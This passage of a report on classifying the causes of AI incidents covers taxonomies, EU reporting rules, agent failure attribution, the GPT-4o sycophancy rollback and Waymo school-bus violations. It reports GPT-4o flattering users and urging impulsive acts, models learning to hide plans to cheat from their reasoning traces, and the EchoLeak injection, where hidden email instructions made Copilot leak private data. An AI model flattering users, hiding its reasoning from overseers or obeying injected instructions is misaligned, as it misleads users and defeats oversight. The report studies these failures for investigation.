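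### Microsoft's list and the road-vehicle standard

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) lists 17 ways in which a system can fail, of which 11 are deliberate attacks and six are unintended. "Distributional shifts" is one of the six, but it overlaps with other entries. "Common corruption" covers tilted, zoomed or noisy images, so if the eye clinic's new camera took noisier photographs, that failure would fit both entries. "Incomplete testing" means that developers did not test the system in the realistic conditions it was meant for. A car that crashes in snow after being tested only in summer could be classified under both "incomplete testing" and "distributional shifts".

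The entry in Microsoft's list closest to an edge case is "natural adversarial examples", meaning ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong without any tampering. This definition is circular in the same way as Koopman's definition of an edge case. "Incomplete testing" is the only unintended failure on the list that points directly to a decision by the developers. The list is a set of terms, with no sample of coded incidents to check.

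ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. It divides the explanation into a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is something in the driving situation, such as a low sun, that sets off the dangerous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the weakness in the vehicle that makes that behaviour possible. It can lie in the specification, if engineers wrote incomplete or unsuitable requirements, or in performance, if a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough.

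Recording the triggering condition separately from the system's insufficiencies works well for the Uber crash in Tempe. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The software kept changing its label for her, which was a performance insufficiency. The rule that discarded her past movement was probably an insufficiency of specification. Listing the two insufficiencies separately shows that they need different repairs.

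The standard doesn't separate edge cases from distribution shift, because a triggering condition can be something that was always rare or something that has recently become common. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, but a known scenario can still be rare. For example, engineers may know that snow is dangerous and still have little data on it. An investigator can distinguish the two causes by recording how often the triggering condition occurred before release and how often it occurs now. The two categories also cover only the vehicle and its specification, so Uber's decision to remove the second operator would need a separate entry.

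### Taxonomies built from incident reports

More recent schemes start from collections of incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video into 14 failure modes in four categories. It attributes most of the incidents to problems with how people used the systems.

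Their scheme covers human actions more fully than GMF does, because they define a failure mode to include the actions of a system's creators and users. However, they coded the issue that "most proximally" contributed to each harm, so a management decision made months earlier would usually go unrecorded. Some of their technical modes also describe the output without specifying its cause. "Hallucination", for example, means that a model made something up, which could result from an unusual question, outdated training data or a server fault.

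The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy is much coarser. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such schemes, summarises its three questions as who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. An edge case and a distribution shift would normally get the same answers (the AI, unintentionally, after deployment). An analyst could trace either one to a human decision made before deployment, but the record would then omit the technical cause.

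Other schemes classify harms or responses instead of causes. The AI Harm Taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) records what kind of harm occurred. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify what people did afterwards in *When AI Fails, What Works?* They began with 9,705 news articles and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them, to which they assigned 23,994 labels. One incident can produce many articles, so the number of separate incidents is smaller.

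Their categories include testing, data governance and incident investigation, so organisations feature prominently. But a company's response to an incident is weak evidence of what caused it. The company may retrain a model because it knows how to do that. It may also avoid or deny the problem, and "Avoidance & Denial" is one of the four categories they added to an existing list.

| Scheme | Separates edge cases from shift? | Room for organisational causes? | Sample and coding |
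|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | No, except for "Concept Drift" | No | 41 incidents at first, 188 by 2024 |
| Microsoft's list | Partly: it names shifts, but the entries overlap | Little beyond "incomplete testing" | None |
| ISO 21448 | No, but it separates the trigger from the weakness | Not in these two categories | None |
| Li and colleagues | Not with labels such as "hallucination" | Some, if close to the harm | 499 incidents, two coders |
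| MIT causal taxonomy | No | Only as "human" | Designed for risks, later applied to incidents |
| CSET harm taxonomy | No, it classifies harms | No | 214 incidents by 2024 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | No, it classifies responses | Yes, but as remedies | 6,893 articles |

HFACS, the aviation taxonomy, has the opposite gap from GMF. It has detailed categories for supervisors and managers but almost none for a model's failures. An investigator can use more than one scheme for the same incident, and the AI Incident Database allows this. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database.

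### Whether coders agree

There is little evidence on whether different people would choose the same labels. Pittaras and McGregor give no agreement figure for GMF. Paeth and colleagues write that repeatedly revising the CSET taxonomy's definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. Annotators are likely to find it harder to agree on causes than on the harms covered by that taxonomy, because news reports usually describe the harms.

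Li and colleagues had two people practise on a random 10% of the incidents, code the rest independently and settle every disagreement by discussion. This is a sensible way to produce final labels, but the labels don't show how often the two disagreed at first, and a different pair might have agreed on different ones.

As with the arrows in an AcciMap, raw agreement can make a classification scheme look more reliable than it is. Suppose two people code 100 incidents. Both apply "generalization failure" to 20 of them, each applies it to another 10 that the other does not, and neither applies it to the remaining 60. They agree on 80 incidents. But each used the label 30% of the time, so they would agree on about 58 by chance. Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only moderate.

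Pittaras and McGregor propose treating disagreement between annotators as information, arguing that annotators will disagree most about systems whose failures are opaque. That is sometimes true, but annotators may also disagree because a label is vague, in which case the label needs a better definition.

Agreement between annotators can also be misleading, because the GMF procedure has them look up the causes that others gave for similar incidents before choosing their own. If the first annotators guessed that mistranslations come from "Distributional Bias", later annotators are more likely to choose it too. The count for that label would then rise without any new evidence about translation systems. Annotators should choose their own labels before looking at earlier ones.

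### Why public reports rarely settle the cause

News reports seldom include the number of successful encounters, which would help identify an edge case, or dated records, which would help identify a distribution shift. Reporters usually describe one harm to one person, and the company involved may have said very little.

In Incident 145 in the database, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A low yellow moon may well be an edge case, but the report of a single mistake doesn't show how often the same software handled the moon correctly, or whether an earlier version had the problem. Paeth and colleagues note that many entries on car crashes lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, even when their causes may differ.

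Dates can be just as hard to find. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, so nobody can compare the periods before and after.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that nobody can obtain. A company may have the logs and keep them private, or the logs may never have existed. Even a developer may be unable to judge whether an input was rare, because many companies build products on models that someone else trained and may not know what was in the training data. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) found that poor documentation was among the problems these developers face.

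Experts fill these gaps with general knowledge. An annotator who knows that translation models struggle with dialects will reasonably suspect the dialect in incident 72, but this is still a guess based on what usually goes wrong. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that coding an incident takes about three to five minutes once the necessary labels exist, which is enough time to read the reports but far too little to test a cause.

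The counts can't show how common each cause is, because the number of "generalization failures", 68, depends on which incidents journalists covered, volunteers submitted and annotators chose to code. The classification is more useful as an index that an engineer building a translation system, for example, can use to look up past failures and test for each suspected cause.

Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposes that the US government oversee a mandatory repository of first-hand reports, which officials could investigate. It also suggests an anonymous channel, modelled on aviation's, for engineers who fear retaliation. Even with mandatory reporting, a company could still submit a guess about the cause.

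### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. A "serious incident" under the Act involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses don't count.

The more detailed rules on causes apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The law firm act legal, in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists the nine items that a full report must contain. One is a root cause analysis, which has to describe:

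- the model's outputs that led to the incident, directly or indirectly
- the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs
- any safeguards that failed or that someone got around.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires providers to include the root cause analysis in their final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The first report covers the events, the harm, the evidence and the response. It is due within two days of the provider learning of its model's involvement if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. Providers must also state what information they still lack and keep their records for at least five years.

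An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures. The provider will therefore often have chosen a repair before it has to submit a final explanation, and it may be tempted to report whatever cause the repair addresses. A dated record of each suspected cause, written before the repair, would make it easier to detect when a provider has done this.

Under the code, providers don't have to say whether a failure was an edge case or a distribution shift. A provider could list the prompt that led to the harm without saying how often people send similar ones. That information would fit under another of the nine items, which covers related patterns found by monitoring, including data on near misses. A failure of oversight also belongs in the root cause analysis, because the code's definition of safeguards includes governance measures such as assigning responsibility for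 risk.

For high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices or hiring tools, the rules cover causes in less detail. Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so retraining a model the day after an accident could break the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of these reports, which is a good reason to record causes consistently.

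It is less clear when these duties begin. The Commission originally planned for August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI covered by product-safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which does not contain Article 73. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the deal was still provisional, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules. The sections that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

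The Omnibus will also make the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Report forms differ in how thoroughly they cover causes. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template starts with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause. In the OECD's framework, reporters state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The framework also has categories for human error, misuse and overreliance, and space to describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The OECD's form is more likely to reveal an organisational cause, but its categories also make it easy for a reporter to tick a box before anyone has investigated.

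### Recording several causes

An organisation can keep a better record than any of these schemes requires. The following rules should help:

1. **Describe the failure before explaining it.** "The car braked late for a person pushing a wheelchair at night" will still be true if the explanation changes.
2. **Give each proposed cause its own row.** Include causes in the data, the model, the code, the actions of users and the decisions of managers.
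3. **Name the baseline.** Say what "rare" or "shifted" is measured against.
4. **Rate the causal link separately from the fact.** It may be certain that a company skipped a test and doubtful that the test would have caught the fault.
5. **Tie each confidence level to evidence.** "Established" could mean that a replay, a log or a comparison of rates supports the cause and excludes its main rivals. "Probable" could mean that the evidence favours it but a rival remains, and "possible" that it fits the facts but nobody has tested it.
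6. **Keep the rejected causes.** Record the test that ruled each one out, so that nobody has to repeat it.
7. **Date every change.** Save the old entry, with the name of whoever revised it and why.

Applied to the Uber crash, with the evidence in the NTSB's final report, part of the record might look like this:

| Proposed cause | Confidence that it contributed | Evidence | What would settle it |
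|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was watching her phone | Established | The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause | – |
| The software discarded an object's past movement when its label changed | Probable | The car's log | Replaying the log with the history kept |
| Uber rarely checked recordings of its operators | Probable | The NTSB named ineffective oversight as a contributing factor | Comparing operators' phone use before and after regular checks |
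| Edge-case brittleness on people pushing bicycles at night, relative to Uber's test roads | Possible | The labels changed repeatedly in one encounter | Staged repeats and a count of similar encounters |
| A distribution shift since earlier drives on the route | No evidence found | The car was on its second lap of an established route | Comparing dated logs of the route |

The confidence levels don't have to add up to 100%, because a failure can have several necessary causes, as when a rare kind of input that the system handles badly becomes more common. If the form required a total of 100%, the investigator would have to understate their confidence in at least one cause.

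Confidence should fall as an explanation moves further from the harm. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that a gap in the training data caused a failure and, if it did, 70% sure that a budget cut caused the gap. They should be only 56% sure that the budget cut led to the failure in this way (0.8 × 0.7). Recording 70% beside the budget cut would ignore the uncertainty in the first step.

When two people code the same incidents, the organisation should save each person's answers before the two discuss them. It can then calculate agreement for each label and rewrite the definitions of labels with low agreement.

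The maintainers of an incident database should also check how often the causes recorded at each confidence level prove correct. They can use incidents that were first coded from news reports and later officially investigated. If investigators confirm only 12 of 20 causes marked "almost certain", the label has been right 60% of the time. Readers should then discount the other "almost certain" entries, at least until someone has checked more of them.

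## Applying the distinction to general-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, accepts almost any task people can put into words. Many companies also use these models to build agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Investigators can still test for edge cases and distribution shifts, but the tests need a baseline, which is harder to find for these systems.

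### Which baselines remain usable

Outsiders rarely know what a general-purpose model's training data contains, so they can't tell whether an input was rare in it. The range of uses is also so broad that hardly any request falls outside it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, "across every culture and context".

An agent's actions affect which inputs it encounters next. Suppose a travel-booking agent misreads a date at step 3 and, as a result, reaches a cancellation form by step 10. The form is rare in the logs because successful bookings almost never lead to it. An investigator who starts from the form could record an edge case, even though the agent's original failure was on an ordinary page.

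Longer tasks can produce more failures even if the agent is as reliable at each step as before. If 1% of steps contain a fatal error, about 18% of 20-step tasks will fail, and about 39% of 50-step tasks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, and they warn insurers that models based on past losses will lag behind.

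Three baselines are still usable:

- **Evaluation sets.** The developer knows exactly what these contain, so they show whether anyone tested a kind of request before release. They don't show how common it is in use.
- **Past traffic.** This shows what changed, if someone kept it. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default in 2025, according to Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and some customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. A company that wants to compare this year with last year has to save a sample in advance.
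- **The stated scope of use.** Usage policies and instructions to the model show what the company claimed the system could do. If a car dealership tells its chatbot to act as a salesman and a customer asks for help with homework, the request is outside the dealership's scope but ordinary for the model underneath.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt methods such as HFACS to agents. They sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that passes inputs to the model and carries out its actions).

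| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example | Where an edge case or a shift would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | A changed system prompt led xAI's Grok to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations | Too few examples of a rare request, or examples from outdated conditions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A support agent gives generic advice because a usage limit blocks access to the customer's orders | The rare request itself, or a change in requests, tools or documents |
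| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and action | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans a duplicate | The mistake the agent makes with the rare or changed input |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of cause. The term "cognitive error" describes visible mistakes and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

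Edge cases and distribution shifts don't fit into a single row, because each involves a mismatch between the system and its context. A gap in the training data does no harm until someone sends the missing kind of request. The record also needs to show how often such requests occur before and after release, as with triggering conditions under ISO 21448. The framework's list of useful information doesn't include this frequency, although dated logs could supply it.

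Ezell and colleagues also give a reason not to treat "distribution shift" as a complete explanation. They describe two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. A database could file both as collisions caused by distribution shift, omitting the details engineers need for a repair.

Attackers create another problem for tests based on frequency. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Such emails may have been almost absent from past traffic, which would make them edge cases. But an attacker can send thousands of them tomorrow, so their past frequency is a poor predictor of future risk.

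Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions and the harmful output. They couldn't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working through a task.

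A reasoning trace is useful evidence, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Training that penalises a model for openly planning to cheat can teach it to hide such plans. Companies should therefore also keep records of what happened outside the model, including each tool's version, its state before and after every action, any errors, and the permissions the agent had. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims, which would give companies a financial reason to keep these records.

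### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

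OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes a shorter statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

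OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

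"Edge case" is a poor explanation, because the behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days. "Distribution shift" is also weak, because users' requests probably changed little over one weekend. OpenAI reports that the restored version gave more balanced answers. Since this was in effect a test of an earlier version on similar traffic, the result suggests that the cause was a change between the versions.

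A slower shift in use may have made the failure more harmful. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. That could help explain the missing test, but the company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy. Its published guidelines for model behaviour also had a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025). The model was breaking a known rule in conversations that were ordinary for its stated scope of use.

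The failure resembles that of the hospital model that predicted cost instead of need. A thumbs-up is a stand-in for a good answer, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. More ratings of the same kind could have made the model worse. The likely root causes are the lack of a required test for sycophancy and a release process that gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. OpenAI has promised to change both.

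The technical explanation is less certain, since OpenAI says only that the changes "may have" caused the problem in combination. Engineers could test this by training a version with each possible combination of the changes, which would mean eight versions for three changes. Undoing one change at a time could mislead them, because if the problem occurs only with all three, removing any one will fix it and make that change look like the sole cause.

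Fortune also reported that a hacker claimed to have compared the system prompts of the sycophantic and restored versions and found differences that could explain the behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as an emergency fix, so some of those differences may have been part of that fix.

### Finding the step where a run failed

An agent's log can contain more than 100 steps, so an investigator first has to find the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can do this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

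The researchers then gave the logs to a language model acting as a judge. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The judge was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, with an accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at naming the step containing the mistake when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

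Identifying the agent responsible for a failure doesn't show that the explanation of the failure is correct. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested a judge that read the whole log, using the part of the Who&When dataset with the longest runs. The judge identified the right agent in about 60% of runs but the right step in only 7%.

Newer methods do better by tracing how information moves between steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the wrong answer and also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use a similar approach:

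1. Record which steps use information from earlier ones.
2. Flag steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. Trace where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated or corrected it.
4. Choose the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the group gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the experts' label.

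| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judges of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

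The improvement isn't just due to newer language models. The same model that DeFA used to reach 52.7% found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it read the whole log at once. DeFA named the wrong step in nearly half of runs, but it was within three steps of the right one in 71.7%, so a person could use its answer to decide where to start reading.

Missing records explain some of the errors. Who&When mostly preserves what agents wrote and omits what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably locate the failure from the logs in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They collected 220 failed runs with full records. A judge found the right step in 30% of these runs, compared with 17% without the inputs and system description. Accuracy rose to 33% when the judge could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

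Which step an investigator blames also depends on how the decisive step is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the invention. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, since the run was recoverable until the check failed. An investigator should record both errors, because improving either agent could prevent the next failure.

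### What the high scores measure

The last row of the table uses the Who&When Pro dataset. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, but planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that planted errors can be extremely easy to recognise. A simple classifier that classified each step separately, using only its words, found the planted error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent. In 310 of those runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error, as a side effect of the planting. Judges trained on these runs scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained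 judges' accuracy fell by at most nine.

The trained judges were therefore also vulnerable to distribution shift. They had learned from runs in which the reasoning stopped at the error, and they failed when it continued. DeFA wasn't trained on the labels, so this result doesn't show that it also relied on where the reasoning stopped, but its score on natural failures is a better guide for an investigator.

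Agent failures often have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failures by agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task. Researchers usually label such a failure at the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time across the tests. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

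They also tested a monitor that flags runs whose text looks unlike that of successful runs. Its AUC was 0.81 when one language model played the customer but only 0.55 when a different one did. Changing the customer model was a distribution shift for the monitor, and it reduced the monitor's performance to close to chance.

Correctly identifying the step where an agent went wrong gives only the proximate cause of the failure. The investigator can then restore the agent's state just before that step and rerun it, perhaps 50 times. If the error recurs in 45 of the runs, the agent has a repeatable weakness in that situation, and the investigator can vary features of the situation to see which ones matter. If the error recurs once, chance is a better explanation.

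To test for a shift, the investigator should compare the inputs that came from outside the agent, such as users' requests, web pages and tool results. If a new version of an agent opens twice as many web pages, it will encounter more unusual ones even if the web hasn't changed. Some failures don't originate in the agent. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), researchers set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused them.

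### A study of 150 incidents

Many AI products combine a language model with other components, such as a search engine that finds relevant documents for it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They attributed 11 of the incidents (7.3%) to "query-document distribution shift", presumably a mismatch between the questions people ask and the documents the system searches. Even if the 150 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 4% to 13%.

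A more common cause was "index drift", which accounted for 10.7%. The term can describe an engineering fault as well as a gradual change in the world. In one case, a scheduled job replaced the software that turns documents into numbers for searching, but not the software that does the same for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and the documents retrieved for them fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A statistical test would have detected a shift, but retraining the language model would have been the wrong repair.

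None of the 15 most common failure types in the study refers to rare inputs, though edge cases may still have occurred. In one incident, a tool returned a malformed reply and the system kept retrying over a weekend, which cost $2,400. Paul and Nandy classify this as an endless loop. The malformed reply may have been an edge case, but a limit on retries would have prevented the expense whether or not such replies were rare.

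In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong answers while its health checks passed. Operators took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Paul and Nandy suggest checking quality between components. In their experiments, such checks caught 73% of silent failures. One check raised an alarm if average similarity fell below 0.62, which would have caught the nine-day failure. However, they tested it on a single system with faults they had designed.

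The percentages are a rough guide to what these teams recorded. The two researchers who classified the incidents reached a kappa of 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling their answers, so their initial agreement is unknown. They left out organisational failures and any incident without a documented root cause, including failures that nobody could explain.

A documented cause can also be wrong. The study attributes one incident to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, causing a test for exact equality to fail. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic stores both numbers as the same value, so the test should have passed. Unless the programs compared the numbers as text or used an unusual format, something else caused the failure, and replaying the original data through both programs would have revealed the mistake.

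## A worked investigation of driverless cars passing stopped school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its folding stop sign, called a stop arm, is extended. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas. Waymo has reported no collisions from this behaviour.

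The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, are both looking into the incidents. By mid-November 2026 neither had announced a final finding on the cause, and the most detailed technical explanation came from Waymo itself. An outsider can still work out what evidence each possible cause would produce, compare that with the public record, and list the data needed to determine the cause.

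### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from official documents. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) is the notice that opened the federal inquiry. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) is the school district's letter to Waymo. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is the form on which Waymo described the defect, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one incident. The dates for the start of the school year, the 1 December citation and the November 2026 query come from news reports.

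| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year starts in Austin |
| 20 August | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of its cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in all affected cars |
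| 20 November | The Austin district reports 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation from the district |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote worker wrongly tells a stopped car that a bus has no active signals |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair worked |

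According to NHTSA, the car in Atlanta approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus and drove past its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA knew of only this incident when it opened the inquiry, but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo told NHTSA that the first known event caused by the defect also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. This may or may not be the Atlanta incident, which NHTSA learned of from the media. NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped, and Waymo found its event through its own monitoring. An investigator would need the location and vehicle number to tell whether these were one event or two.

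The Austin school district complained on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates, and concluded that the updates were not working. But some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* dates one citation to 1 December, which is better evidence about the repair if the violation itself happened after 17 November.

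Later dates also need checking. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. However, 13 December was a Saturday, when few school buses run. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives the district's total as 23 in late January, and the NTSB mentions another incident on 14 January. A list with one row per event, including the video's time stamp and the car's software version, would resolve these differences.

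### What the cars did

The incidents appear to involve more than one kind of failure. Waymo's recall covers cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on too early. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin videos also show cars that did not stop first. In some cases, a car passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second.

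Some incidents also remain unexplained. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, Waymo had not linked the other seven violations to the defect when it filed the recall. They may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not have finished matching them.

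An investigator should sort the incidents by behaviour before looking for a cause. Cars that never slowed may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals. Cars that stopped and then left had probably recognised something, so the investigator should look at the decision to leave. If the investigator combines the two groups, a repair that works for one may look like a partial success for both.

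### Whether stopped school buses were an edge case

School buses in general are probably too common to count as an edge case. According to Blad, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". With about 3,000 cars and at least 2,000 encounters a week, an average car would meet a school bus about once every ten days. Buses also run on regular routes at regular times, so engineers could easily have foreseen these encounters.

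The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect span about seven weeks. At 2,000 to 5,000 encounters a week, that would be one citation for every 1,200 to 3,000 encounters. This rate is only a rough estimate, because Peña's figure dates from a later month and many encounters may not have required the car to stop. The citations also leave out violations that no camera recorded. Still, it seems that these encounters were common and that the cars usually handled them well.

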